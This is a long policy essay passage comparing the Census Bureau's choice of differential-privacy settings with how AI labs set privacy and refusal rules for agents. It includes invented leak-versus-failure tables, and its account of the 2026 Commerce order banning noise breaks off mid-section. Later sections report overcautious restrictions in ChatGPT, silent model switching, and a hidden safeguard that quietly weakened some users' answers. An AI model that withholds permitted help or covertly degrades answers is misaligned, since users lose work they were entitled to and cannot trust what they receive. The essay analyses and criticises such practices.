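The main reply comes from *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, most of whose authors worked for the Bureau. The worst-case limit must hold for every procedure with the same budget, including one that uses the whole budget to expose a single person. The Bureau spread its budget over millions of figures and added separate noise to each, so the paper calculates what a snoop could learn from that arrangement.

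The calculation assumes a snoop who knows everyone else's answers and is trying to decide which of two possible records is Jessie's. The snoop picks the second record only when the evidence is strong enough. The table shows how often the snoop would be right when Jessie's record is the second one, depending on how many false alarms the snoop accepts when it is the first.

| False alarms accepted | Correct detections with the 2020 noise | Limit for any method with the same rho |
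|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 70% |
| 5% | 74% | 95% |
| 10% | 84% | 96% |

If the published data revealed nothing about Jessie, the detection rate would equal the false alarm rate. Suppose the snoop tries this on 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the second record, and accepts a 5 percent false alarm rate. The snoop would correctly pick out 74 of the 100 and wrongly pick out 45 of the other 900, so about 62 percent of the picks would be right. Random picks would be right 10 percent of the time.

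These results partly support the defenders, because 330 million greatly overstates what anyone could learn from the published tables. But a detection rate of 74 percent is high for data that the law requires the Bureau to keep confidential. The best argument for the final settings is that real snoops know much less and usually want a narrower fact. When the Bureau repeated its reconstruction attack on data from the new system, the attack did little better than guessing about distinctive people, which supports this argument.

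How well the settings protect someone depends on what a snoop is trying to learn. The June settings had a higher total epsilon than the April settings but a smaller block-level budget, so they better protect some facts about where a person lives. Suppose a snoop already knows everything about Jessie except which of two neighbouring blocks in the same block group she lives on. Only the block-level figures can help the snoop find out. By the standard formula for bell-shaped noise, applied to the budgets above, a snoop who accepts 5 percent false alarms would detect the right block about 27 percent of the time with the April settings and 12 percent with the June settings.

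An agency that has to defend a large epsilon should therefore publish results like these alongside it, for specific facts and for snoops with specific knowledge. People can judge whether a 12 percent chance of detection is acceptable much more easily than whether an epsilon of 19.61 is.

### A worked example for an agent

The developer of an AI agent can compare settings in the same way, measuring lost utility by the number of failed tasks. Suppose, with all numbers invented, that a developer tests three settings, from least to most cautious, on the same 10,000 tasks. The last three columns show the total loss, measured in failed tasks, if each leak counts as much as 1, 10 or 30 failed tasks.

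| Setting | Leaks | Failed tasks | Cost at 1 | Cost at 10 | Cost at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 150 | 270 | 1,350 | 3,750 |
| B | 40 | 300 | 340 | 700 | 1,500 |
| C | 10 | 900 | 910 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

No setting has both fewer failed tasks and fewer leaks than another, so the test results alone are not enough to choose between them. The choice also depends on how many failed tasks one leak counts as. If that number is w, the total loss is 300 + 40w for B and 900 + 10w for C, and the two are equal when w is 20. The same comparison for A and B gives a w of about 1.9. A is therefore the best setting when w is below about 1.9, B when it is between about 1.9 and 20, and C when it is above 20.

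A developer who chooses B has accepted a weight in that range, even if nobody wrote it down. A developer who uses a cap or a target has also accepted a weight. A cap of 50 leaks per 10,000 tasks leads to B, a cap of 20 leads to C, and a limit of 200 failed tasks leads to A. If the developer states only the cap, users cannot tell that moving from B to C means 20 more failed tasks for every leak prevented.

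Stating the weight gives people something specific to dispute. A patients' group could argue that one leak is as bad as at least 50 failed tasks, and a business customer could argue for five. The developer could also ask users how many failed tasks they would accept to prevent one leak, although their answers may not match what they do. The weight does not have to be exact, because if everyone's estimates fall between 5 and 15, they all support B.

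The test results are uncertain too. Only 10 leaks occurred under C, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 18 per 10,000 tasks. If the other figures were exact, the weight at which C becomes better than B could be anywhere from 17 to 27. A developer whose chosen weight is close to 20 should run a larger test before deciding.

A statistical agency has to choose one epsilon for everyone, but each user of an agent could choose their own setting. This makes sense when the user would suffer from both a leak and a failed task. It does not work for facts about other people, because a user in a hurry may be happy to risk a colleague's secrets.

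### Stricter settings for more harmful leaks

An average weight can lead to the wrong choice if some leaks do far more harm than others. Suppose sending a colleague someone's private phone number is as bad as 2 failed tasks, and telling an employer about someone's diagnosis is as bad as 100. The next table splits the same leaks into minor and severe.

| Setting | Failed tasks | Minor leaks | Severe leaks | Total cost |
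|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 110 | 10 | 1,370 |
| B | 300 | 30 | 10 | 1,360 |
| C | 900 | 9 | 1 | 1,018 |
| C for sensitive tasks, A for the rest | 225 | 110 | 1 | 545 |

Under A, the average leak does as much harm as about 10 failed tasks, the weight that made B the best choice before. But B prevents only minor leaks, so the leaks that remain are much more harmful on average. C now results in the least harm overall of the three original settings.

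The last row uses C only for tasks where a severe leak is possible. It assumes that 1,000 of the 10,000 tasks involve sensitive facts, that all the severe leaks and none of the minor ones happen in those tasks, and that failures are spread evenly over all tasks. The combination costs about half as much as C alone because the agent no longer fails hundreds of harmless tasks to protect phone numbers. The Bureau did something similar when it moved its budget away from single blocks.

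To use two settings, the agent has to recognise which tasks are sensitive, and the tests by Hu and colleagues and by Staab and colleagues suggest that agents often fail to do this. But even if the agent recognised only half of the sensitive tasks, the total loss in this example would be about 958, still slightly lower than if it used setting C for every task.

Failed tasks also differ in importance. A missed restaurant booking is a nuisance, but a missed clinic appointment could harm someone's health. If each failed clinic booking counted as much as 20 ordinary failures, a very cautious setting could harm patients more than the leaks it prevents. For each kind of task, the developer should weigh the harm from leaks against the harm from failures, instead of assuming that sensitive tasks always call for the most caution.

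### What AI companies publish

OpenAI and Anthropic publish principles and test results, but neither OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 nor Anthropic's constitution for Claude specifies how many failed tasks would be acceptable to prevent one leak. Anthropic reported that its safeguards caused Fable 5 to pass requests to a weaker model in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. That figure is useful, but it does not show the highest rate Anthropic would accept or how much harm the safeguards would have to prevent.

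OpenAI's published formula for training safe completions comes closer, because multiplying helpfulness by safety sets how much of one can make up for a loss of the other. A response that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety gets a reward of 0.54. A perfectly safe response gets the same reward with a helpfulness score of 0.54, so raising safety from 0.9 to 1 offsets a 10 percent loss of helpfulness. This rate applies to scores for single responses during training, and users can't work out from it how many failed errands OpenAI would accept to keep one diagnosis from an employer.

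A company that did not want to publish a weight could publish a target modelled on the Bureau's. It would name the uses that matter, the largest acceptable loss and the smallest group the target covers. For example, it could promise that, for any occupation with at least 100 test tasks, its rules on withholding would change the outcome of no more than 5 percent of tasks beyond those that change by chance. The assistant in the earlier example would miss this target, because its rules changed the outcome of an extra 20 percent of the nurses' tasks. The company would also need a cap on leaks, with a stricter cap for severe ones, so that it could not meet the target by disclosing more.

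## Publishing the settings and answering users who object

In the censuses of 1990, 2000 and 2010, the US Census Bureau altered its published figures without revealing by how much. For 2020 it published the algorithm, the computer code and the privacy-loss budget, so researchers could account for the changes in their calculations. Publishing these details also made many people aware for the first time that the Bureau altered census data, and a long dispute followed.

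### Secret swapping and published noise

Record swapping protects people less well if outsiders know the details. A snoop who knew that the Bureau had swapped very few households of a certain kind could trust a match with one of them. The Bureau therefore kept its swapping rates secret, and outsiders can only guess at even the national rate. In *Differential Perspectives*, boyd and Sarathy (2022) infer from slides the Bureau presented in 2021 that the national rate was between 2 and 4 percent in 2010.

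Differential privacy does not need this secrecy, because the guarantee holds even if a snoop knows exactly how the Bureau generates the noise, as long as the random numbers stay secret. Philip Leclerc of the Census Bureau gave this openness as one reason for choosing the method, according to the proceedings of a December 2019 National Academies workshop.

The statistician Gong (2022), in *Transparent Privacy is Principled Privacy*, shows why openness matters to anyone who does more than look up a total. Her numbers fit an invented example in which the number of jobs in an area depends on the number of shops:

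jobs = −5 + 4 × shops + random variation

The number of shops has an average of 10 and a variance of 10. An agency adds noise to both figures at an epsilon of 0.25, which gives the noise a variance of 2 / 0.25², or 32. An analyst who ignores the noise will find far fewer jobs for each extra shop, however many areas the data cover:

4 × 10 / (10 + 32) ≈ 0.95

The noise changes the shop counts but not the real number of jobs, so the link between them looks weaker. For an area with 20 shops, the true relationship predicts 75 jobs, but the one the analyst estimates predicts about 45.

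If the agency publishes the variance of the noise, the analyst can correct the error. The noisy shop counts have a variance of 42, and the noise accounts for 32 of that, which leaves 10 for the true counts. Multiplying the estimate of 0.95 by 42/10 brings it back to about 4. The corrected estimate is less certain than one from the original data, but it is right on average. If the agency swaps data without publishing the swapping rate, the analyst can't tell how large a correction to make.

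Ford and Danahy (2021), in *Understanding Differential Privacy and Its Impact on 2020 Census Data*, saw a use for this in voting rights cases. Expert witnesses could attach a margin of error for the privacy noise to their estimates of how different racial groups vote, which they could never do for swapping. Ford and Danahy were unsure whether judges would accept census figures with margins of error.

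The correction works only on the noisy figures the software first produces. The Bureau then adjusted those figures to remove negative counts and make the totals agree, and no simple formula describes the errors in the adjusted figures. Gong considers this adjustment a threat to the method's transparency. Outside experts asked the Bureau to release the unadjusted figures too, but some lawyers feared that a second set of figures, with negative and fractional counts, would complicate redistricting.

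The Bureau eventually released the noisy figures from before the adjustment. But in the comparison by Kenny and colleagues, the average error in a block's population was 39 people in those figures and 5 after the adjustment. Analysts who wanted figures they could correct therefore had to accept much larger errors.

### Test releases and complaints

The Bureau began consulting data users in July 2018, when it published a notice asking which census tables they used and why. It wanted to know which figures most needed to be accurate, but it did not explain this in the notice, and it warned that it might publish less detail than before. According to boyd and Sarathy, users replied that they needed all of the data. This did little to help the Bureau set priorities, but it had given users no reason to rank their needs.

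From October 2019 to April 2021, the Census Bureau published five sets of test data based on the 2010 census. The table shows users' main complaints and what the Bureau did about them. It draws on the Bureau's announcement of the final settings and the National Academies' *Impact of New Confidentiality-Protection Methods on 2020 Census Data Products* (2023).

| Complaint | Response |
|---|---|
| Large errors in tribal areas and towns | Reorganised the areas the software works through; gave towns more of the privacy-loss budget |
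| Small areas gained people, and racially mixed areas had different errors from uniform ones | Changed the adjustment step |
| Inaccurate figures on race and on occupied housing | Gave these figures more of the budget |
| Occupied homes with nobody in them | Did not fix; advised users to combine blocks |
| Altered population totals for single blocks | Refused to make them nearly exact |

Figures for tribal areas and towns were poor because of how the software divided the country. It worked down from the nation to states, counties, tracts and blocks, making each level agree with the one above. Many places don't fit into this hierarchy. About 40 percent of incorporated towns and cities cross a census tract boundary, and almost 40 percent of American Indian reservations cross a county line. The Bureau had to add up their totals from several pieces, each with its own error. According to the National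 Academies, the Bureau did not seem to realize how large this problem was until users presented their comparisons at the 2019 workshop. The Bureau then gave tribal areas in each state a separate branch of the hierarchy.

The empty homes appeared instead because the software handled people and housing separately, with no link between them. As a result, some blocks had residents but only vacant homes, and others had an average of less than one person per household. A committee of state population officials suggested keeping the number of occupied homes exact and putting at least one person in each. The Bureau did not adopt this suggestion, and the official 2020 data contained the same impossible results. At least two companies now sell versions of the data with these results smoothed out.

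Local officials were also troubled by the altered block totals because they felt that a census that changed a town's population on purpose was hardly a census. In 2017 the Bureau had planned to keep every block's population exact, as it had with swapping, but in 2018 it proposed guaranteeing exact totals only for states.

### Why openness increased distrust

The Bureau answered complaints with blog posts, newsletters, webinars and more test data, but relations got worse. To find out why, boyd and Sarathy drew on 47 interviews and four years of fieldwork, and showed drafts to 54 people on different sides of the dispute. Both had ties to the Bureau, which had let boyd observe its work and partly funded Sarathy.

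In their account, the two sides disagreed about what census data are. Bureau scientists had been altering published figures since 1990 and regarded them as estimates. They expected users to welcome a method whose effects could finally be measured. Many users believed that the tables included everyone who had answered the census, exactly as they had answered. They learned about swapping, the older method, only when the Bureau began pointing out its faults to justify replacing it. Some felt cheated because the Bureau was now criticising data that it had long asked them to trust and that had served them well.

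The test releases made this worse. The Bureau ran the new method on its unswapped confidential records, but outsiders could compare the results only with the swapped tables. Suppose 10 Asian people lived on a block, the 2010 tables showed 7, and the test data showed 11. The new figure would be off by one, but to an outsider it would look off by four.

Specialists in differential privacy trusted the noise but could not check the effect of the adjustments without the unadjusted figures, so they declined to endorse the whole system. Most privacy groups stayed silent. The Bureau had released an unusual amount of information about its method, but neither its critics nor its natural allies could answer their questions with that information.

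In *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2023) rejected criticism of studies that used the 2010 tables as a benchmark, arguing that the aim had been to evaluate a change of policy. This defence is strong for population totals, which swapping had not changed, but weaker for race.

The belief that earlier data were exact also cannot explain every complaint, since users don't need exact data to know that an occupied home must have someone living in it. Still, boyd and Sarathy convincingly argue that publishing more failed to calm the dispute because the Bureau had never told users how inaccurate the old data were, so the new errors looked like a pure loss.

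### Alabama's lawsuit

In March 2021 Alabama, Congressman Robert Aderholt and two voters sued the Department of Commerce. They argued that the noise would produce false figures in violation of the Census Act, weaken some people's votes and misdirect federal money. They also claimed the Bureau had adopted the method without following proper procedure, and demanded the redistricting data sooner. NPR (2021) reported that sixteen other states supported Alabama.

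Alabama argued that differential privacy was unlawful at any epsilon, so no change to the settings could have satisfied the state. It wanted the Bureau to go back to swapping, although swapping also altered the data.

Three judges refused to block the method that June. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2021) gives a separate reason for each part of the case:

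- **The state:** The law under which Alabama sued lets residents, members of Congress and either house of Congress challenge a statistical method. It does not mention states.
- **Aderholt and the voters:** They could not show that the noise would harm them, because the Bureau had not yet released the data. Alabama's own expert had found that small populations grew in the test data, so some voters might lose nothing.
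- **The procedure:** This complaint was concrete, but the plaintiffs had waited 42 months after the Bureau announced its plan and 27 months after it formally adopted it. The judges did not believe that someone facing urgent harm would wait so long.

One of the judges, Newsom (2021), added in *Memorandum Opinion* that the plaintiffs' explanation of their case had "morphed" as they tried to get around legal obstacles.

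The ruling left the procedural claim pending, but the Bureau released the data in August and Alabama dropped the suit in September, as NBC Chicago reported. The court dismissed the case without prejudice, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, so the plaintiffs could sue again. The judges never decided whether the law allows the Bureau to add noise to redistricting data.

The case shows that a court may have little time to deal with such an objection. Before the release, the harm to voters was speculative. But John Abowd, the Bureau's chief scientist, had warned the court that replacing the method would take at least six or seven months, and the data owed to states were already months late. In practice, the test releases were the users' best chance to change the result.

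### The National Academies' verdict

The National Academies' panel supported the Bureau's aim of better protection and did not reject differential privacy in general. But it concluded that the Bureau had adopted a complicated new method too late, without a census test or a backup plan. The Bureau continued with the method when serious problems appeared.

As a result, users waited longer for less detailed data. The main file on age, households and housing from the 2010 census was complete by August 2011, but its 2020 equivalent did not come out until May 2023. The number of tables for single blocks in that file fell from 73 to 36. The pandemic had delayed the earliest results, but the panel blamed the later delays mainly on the new method.

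The panel valued the published code and settings as a contribution to research but found them of little help to most users. A town planner needs to know how far a figure might be from the truth, but the Bureau's practical advice was only to combine blocks and look at how the method had changed the 2010 data. Users also had no measure they could understand of how much a higher epsilon increased the risk to respondents, so they could not judge whether the extra accuracy justified that risk.

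The Bureau was less open about its reasons. It had justified the change with its simulated attack on the 2010 census, but the panel could not obtain a full description of the experiment. Abowd and colleagues did not publish one until long after the Bureau had made its decision.

The Census Bureau even added noise to information about the quality of the census. For each tract, it published the shares of follow-up responses that came from a household member, from someone else such as a neighbour, and from government records. These shares should add up to roughly 100 percent, but with an epsilon of 3 the totals were often far off. The panel could not see how exact figures would help anyone identify a respondent, and without them users lost a way to tell which areas had reliable counts.

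For 2030 the panel recommended exact population totals for every local government, however small, and a plan for the data by 2027 or 2028. It also wanted more time for consultation. Comments on the test data had been valuable, but deadlines were short, many users lacked the staff to respond, and others never heard about the chance to comment.

### Disputes over AI refusals and switched models

AI companies have also changed what users receive without making the change obvious. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began switching between models automatically. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that a fault in the automatic switching had made GPT-5 seem much less capable on its first day. He promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

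A dispute in late September was more directly about caution. OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT would pass some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, and people who had chosen the older GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering their emotional messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied on X that the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Being able to ask helped only people who already suspected a switch, because anyone else could have taken the unfamiliar answer for GPT-4o's.

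In October 2025 Altman acknowledged that restrictions meant to protect people with mental health problems had made ChatGPT less useful to many others, and said OpenAI would relax them. His statement included no rate for either kind of error, so outsiders could not check whether the old restrictions had been too strict or the new ones would be too loose.

Anthropic's hidden safeguard in Fable 5 resembles the census dispute more closely, because the critics learned about it from Anthropic's system card. If the company had not disclosed the safeguard, it might have avoided the argument, but some users would have unknowingly kept getting deliberately weakened answers. Anthropic could reverse its decision within days, whereas the Bureau publishes a census only once a decade.

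A lab can't simply copy the Bureau's policy of publishing everything. Differential privacy still works when a snoop knows the settings, but a classifier that looks for dangerous requests may not, because someone who knows exactly which wording triggers it can avoid that wording. Classifiers are more like swapping in this respect. The lab can keep the triggers secret and still publish how often the classifier makes mistakes. An attacker learns very little from knowing that it wrongly flags 3 percent of nurses' questions.

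### What a lab should publish

The table shows what a lab could publish about the rules its agent follows on private information. The numbers are invented, and the ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What the agent protects | Health facts, from anyone the user has not approved |
| Leaks | 40 in 10,000 tasks, or 0.4% (0.29–0.54%) |
| Tasks that failed because of the rules | 300 in 10,000, or 3% (2.7–3.4%) |
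| The same failures among nurses | 20 in 100, or 20% (13–29%) |
| Weight | One leak counts as much as 10 failed tasks |

A company should publish the two error rates together, because it can improve either one by making the other worse. The ranges give readers the margins of error that census users lacked. The nurses' range is wide because the lab tested only 100 of their tasks, but even its lower end is more than four times the overall rate. Besides the weight, readers need the reasons for the rules, including evidence of the danger detailed enough for others to check.

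System cards have included some of this information. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 gave the share of harmful requests the model handled safely and the share of harmless requests it refused, both with margins of error. These are the two error rates for dangerous requests, but they do not show how often an agent sends a private fact to the wrong person or leaves out something a clinic needs. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 broke its safety scores down by type of banned content, but a nurse or a biologist cannot tell from those scores how the model will treat their questions.

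These groups need more than averages and percentage changes. When Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85 percent, a biologist who used to get 20 a week could expect about 3, and one who used to get 80 could expect 12. Anthropic would need to publish the fallback rate for people who do that kind of work, before and after the change.

Publishing figures for the previous version also helps a company avoid the trouble the Bureau had with swapping. Suppose an old assistant quietly weakened 6 percent of its answers, and a new one weakens 4 percent but tells the user each time. Users who never knew about the old practice will think the rate has risen from zero. A company that starts notifying users should publish the old rate on the same day, even if that rate is embarrassing.

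Outsiders also need a test version before new rules take effect, early enough for small organisations to run the old and new rules on the same tasks. A lab can avoid the poor benchmark that confused census users by giving testers data on invented people, with a complete list of their private facts and of what each task requires. Testers could then count both leaks and omissions. Similarly, the Bureau and its critics tried early versions of the method on the 1940 census records, which are public. For hazardous knowledge, a lab would have to limit such tests to people it has vetted.

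After launch, users need a way to object when an assistant refuses a request, weakens an answer or discloses something it shouldn't. The company should publish how many complaints it received, how many it upheld and what it changed. The Bureau's June 2021 announcement is a good model because it matched complaints with specific changes and explained why the Bureau had turned one request down. A complaint form for leaks should not require people to repeat the leaked secret. Complaint counts cannot replace the error rates, because users don't report omissions they haven't noticed.

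## Who decides, and who can overrule them

Complaints and published error rates improve a setting only if someone has the authority to change it and chooses to. For decades, career officials at the US Census Bureau made most decisions about disclosure control, with advice from outside scientists. In June 2026 the Secretary of Commerce issued an order banning their main method.

### The board that clears each release

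In 1981 the U.S. Census Bureau set up a panel to check files of individual records before publication, but nobody formally checked the Bureau's tables. *A History of the U.S. Census Bureau's Disclosure Review Board* (McKenna 2019) describes two problems that came to light in the early 1990s. First, Census staff wanted to publish tables that combined six characteristics for small areas, which came close to publishing individual records, and they argued that the panel had no say over tables. Second, staff who published business data mostly chose by hand which figures to suppress. Divisions used different rules, and nobody wanted to change.

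In 1995 the Bureau replaced the panel with the Disclosure Review Board, which reviews tables as well as records. The board includes statisticians, policy staff and people from the divisions that publish the data. McKenna, who chaired it for 14 years, thinks the board could not work without those divisions, because they know their data and their users.

The board can refuse a release. In the late 1990s a Bureau survey asked 12- to 17-year-olds about sex, alcohol and drugs, and promised them confidentiality. Staff planned to publish one file about the teenagers and another about their households. The two files shared enough questions for parents to match them and find their own child's answers, so the board said no. The survey's staff were unhappy, and the board took the matter to the Bureau's executives, who allowed researchers to use the teenagers' file only in secure data centres.

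Staff can also appeal. Under an older Census Bureau guide, project managers put their case to the board in writing. If that fails, a committee of senior officials makes the final decision, though according to the guide, few cases get that far.

Staff can make mistakes in carrying out a good decision. In 2010 the board told a division to add a little random noise to one variable. The programmer added systematic noise instead, which pushed the estimates in one direction. Users noticed the error, and the Bureau withdrew the data and corrected them. From 2011 it recruited "disclosure avoidance officers" in the publishing divisions to check that staff had followed the board's rulings.

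### The committee that sets the budget

Appeals go to the Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee (DSEP), a group of senior officials formed in 2001. The deputy director chairs the committee, which approved the epsilon of 19.61 for the 2020 redistricting data. According to the Census Bureau document *Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee*, the other members include the heads of the census, household survey, business survey and research programmes, the chief privacy officer and the head of communications.

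Officials who need data to publish therefore have to agree with officials responsible for secrecy, but they all work for the Bureau. No town planner, tribal government or privacy group has a seat, so the people harmed by a bad setting depend on Bureau staff to represent them.

Slides by Eleby (2021), *Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee*, list the committee's main decisions. Members heard about the threat of reconstruction in 2016. In February 2018 they suspended the planned 2020 census products and ordered a new protection system. They received the results of the simulated attack on the 2010 census a year later. The committee therefore committed itself before it had those results, although an early start made sense because the Bureau had little time to build a new system. The National Academies later criticised the committee for making the decision "without appropriate consideration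 regarding the utility" of the data, a finding quoted in the Census Project's *National Academies Report Critical of 2020 Census* (2023).

The 2018 decision also required a documented use for every figure the Bureau might publish. In November 2021, when the National Academies' panel was studying the quality of the census, Eleby reported that nobody had documented a need to publish local quality measures. Panel members could examine the measures in private if they swore an oath. For the measures to be published, someone had to make a case, and DSEP could then allocate part of the privacy-loss budget to them. This rule favours large organisations, which have staff to write such cases, and it requires people to justify their need for figures they have never seen.

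### What outside advisers could change

The Bureau twice asked JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, to review its method. JASON's earlier review, *Formal Privacy Methods for the 2020 Census*, found the Bureau's analysis of the weakness in its old method scientifically valid. JASON was more critical in its 2022 review, which said the Bureau had explained its work openly but had "struggled to convince stakeholders" that the balance between privacy and usefulness was right.

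JASON recommended that the Bureau set a standard for acceptable risk, test its data against it and publish the results. It also advised against block-level tables in the main file on age, households and housing, because they carried the greatest risk and were not needed for the file's main uses. The Bureau published some of these tables anyway, but it followed JASON's recommendation to release the unadjusted noisy figures.

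JASON called the current interpretation of Title 13's confidentiality rule incompatible with a modern technical understanding of privacy. Its most far-reaching advice was that the Bureau seek a clarification or an amendment before 2030. A law that defined acceptable risk would have given the Bureau's specialists a firmer basis for their decisions. Without one, whoever has authority over the Bureau decides how much risk to accept.

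*Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), a report by a National Academies panel, called confidentiality "an important but not overriding objective" but gave no number for balancing it against other objectives. The panel could not compel the Census Bureau to follow its advice.

### The principles for the 2030 census

In 2025 the Bureau tried to choose its next method more systematically. The Census Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* sets out seven principles. A good system should:

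- allow a meaningful assessment of disclosure risk;
- allow a meaningful assessment of what protection does to the accuracy and availability of statistics;
- let the agency direct protection where it is needed;
- let the agency direct accuracy where it is needed;
- track how risk accumulates over time;
- be transparent;
- be feasible.

A working group compared ten methods, including suppression, two kinds of rounding, three kinds of swapping, synthetic data and differentially private noise, against these principles. It agreed that differentially private noise was best for protecting the total population of each block. DSEP accepted the recommendation and decided to keep state totals exact. It postponed decisions on the accuracy target for blocks and the protection of facts such as age and race.

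Having learned from 2020, the Bureau discussed the principles in public before applying them, revised them after comments, and planned to make all major decisions by the end of a rehearsal in 2028. But the principles do not rank accuracy against confidentiality, so DSEP could not use them to decide how much of one to give up for the other. In 2026 the Department of Commerce made that choice itself.

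### The order of June 2026

The order, DAO 216-26, took effect on June 4, 2026, and covers the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which produces figures such as gross domestic product. Both must use coarsening wherever they can. They may use suppression as a last resort, if the law rules out coarsening or if coarsening would make a product largely inaccurate or unusable. They may not use noise infusion in any statistical product they release. The Department of Commerce also requires each agency's head to review the law on every product with the department's lawyers before releasing it.

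The Disclosure Review Board and DSEP still exist, but they now work within these limits. One of the board's first jobs was to decide what the ban covered. The order defines noise infusion as adding random values to data, whereas swapping exchanges values between records. The board ruled that swapping counted as noise infusion. Michael Lachanski, a deputy director of the Bureau, explained the ruling to statisticians in August. He said that researchers and the Bureau itself had long classed swapping as noise, and that swapping changes the protected records (Hart 2026, *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*).

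The U.S. Census Bureau allows its staff to use the banned methods in conference presentations and research papers that carry a disclaimer. So a Bureau statistician can show colleagues a table protected by noise but can't publish it as an official statistic.

### The department's reasons

The order makes accurate and objective information a primary aim but does not explain what was wrong with noise. Kristen Eichamer, a department spokesperson, wrote to NPR that "indiscriminate" use of noise had undermined confidence in the department's figures (NPR report, carried by Connecticut Public as *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, 2026). She did not reply when NPR asked for examples.

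At the August meeting, George Cook, the Bureau's acting director, described the order as a blunt statement that the Bureau would publish more or less what it had collected. Bureau officials there argued that noise is hard to explain and that users can see what coarsening and suppression have done. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) adds that the White House budget office had repeatedly raised concerns, and reports that the officials offered anecdotes but no solid research.

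The anger that boyd and Sarathy found among data users gives some support to the department's argument about trust. But much of that anger came from years of undisclosed swapping, so it is weaker evidence that people would distrust noise the Bureau had explained from the start.

### Policy or method?

Critics objected first to the process. The order took effect immediately and without public comment, which Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) calls unprecedented, to its authors' knowledge. The Population Association of America (PAA, 2026) and four other professional bodies predicted in a joint statement that the order would lead to less privacy, less usable data, or both. The department treats the ban as an internal policy, which needs no public notice. DSEP had also adopted differential privacy by internal decision, but the Bureau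 then published test data and changed the settings in response to complaints.

Both sides see the balance between accuracy and confidentiality as a matter of policy. Michael Hawes, a Bureau statistician who chaired the August session, told the audience that the best balance is "inherently a policy decision". Hart, who heads the Data Foundation, a nonpartisan research group, replied that epsilon had been a policy decision too, although Bureau staff had long presented it as a technical one. That is a fair criticism of DSEP, whose members had been deciding how much privacy people should give up while few outsiders realised they could dispute the question.

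The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce’s Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026) suggests that elected or appointed officials should decide how much risk to accept and how much accuracy to demand, and that statisticians should then find the method that meets those demands with the least loss. The Data Foundation takes no position on whether the order should stand, but reads it as a legitimate decision about how far published figures may depart from the originals.

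That reading is generous, because the order bans a method regardless of its results. Suppose, for example, that 100 blocks each have four Asian residents, and the Bureau wants to protect each block's count.

| Method | Published count for one block | Sum of the 100 published counts | Status under the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round to the nearest ten | 0 | 0 | Allowed |
| Round up or down at random | 0 (60% chance) or 10 (40%) | About 400, give or take 49 | DSEP must approve each use; banned for the 2030 census |
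| Add noise with a typical error of 2 | Mostly 2 to 6 | About 400, give or take 20 | Banned |

The true total is 400. Ordinary rounding gives the least accurate result, and the banned method gives the most accurate. The table can't show which method the Bureau should use, because the methods do not protect people equally well. The Bureau could also publish the total separately, and a reader who knows the rounding rule would not mistake a zero for an empty group. But an official who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to allow the first method and ban the third. The Association of Public Data Users makes the same objection in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026). It accepts that accuracy is a legitimate priority but finds that the order does not guarantee it.

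The department could have set an accuracy target and a limit on risk, and let the Bureau find a method that met both. If no method could, the Bureau would have had to show why, and the public would have seen the conflict.

### What has happened to the data

On August 4 the Bureau indefinitely postponed new figures from the American Community Survey, its large annual survey of subjects such as incomes, housing and work. It usually publishes the one-year figures in September. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, wrote to the Secretary of Commerce, blaming the order for the delay and asking the department to resolve it.

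The Bureau published this survey's first figures under the new policy on October 29 (Census State Data Centers, 2026). It had announced population thresholds of 65,000 for the main tables and 20,000 for a simpler set (Census Bureau, 2026). The main threshold had not changed, so the Bureau had not met the order by dropping more of the smaller cities and counties from those tables. The thresholds do not show how much detail it removed within the tables.

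Small places depend on the survey's five-year figures, which normally come out in December. On December 4 the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards a January 2027 release. That release will only partly test the critics' fears, because four of its five years of data will have the old protection. According to Jarosz and colleagues, the first five-year file made entirely without noise will be the one ending in 2029.

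Most economic indicators already use suppression, so they will hardly change, but County Business Patterns needs a new method. BEA has adopted coarsening as its preferred method, and APDU reports that BEA had begun applying the policy to foreign investment figures by June.

Rural areas have the most to lose. In *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities*, Quinterno (2026) notes that 59 percent of North Carolina's towns and cities have 2,500 residents or fewer. If the Bureau has to combine several towns to protect their residents, none of those towns will have its own figures for planning a school or calculating a cancer rate. Officials could apply to use confidential data in a secure centre, but a small town is unlikely to have anyone to send.

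The 2030 census will be the hardest case. Bureau officials warned in August that they last published redistricting data without noise in 1980. Those data had less detail on race, no count of people old enough to vote, and block-level figures for only some areas. John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, expects most mapmakers to find heavily coarsened data unusable. His reputation is at stake because he led the adoption of the method that the order bans, but the officials' comparison with 1980 supports his view.

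The Bureau plans to release test data in 2027. Outsiders can then compare the protected figures with a simulated version of the confidential file. This should avoid the misleading comparisons with swapped data that damaged the 2020 tests.

Jarosz and colleagues also report that leaked plans for 2030 cite the order as a reason to stop asking about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. The plans could change, but if the government adopted them, a rule about protecting answers would have helped to stop the Bureau from asking these questions.

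### Congress, the courts and the next president

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior member of the minority party on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to federal agencies about the order. According to Brookings' *What's the noise?*, she asked whether they had enough technical evidence and had consulted enough experts. Her letter could draw attention to the order but could not reverse it. Congress could reverse it by law, and could also define acceptable risk, a definition JASON had advised the Bureau to seek.

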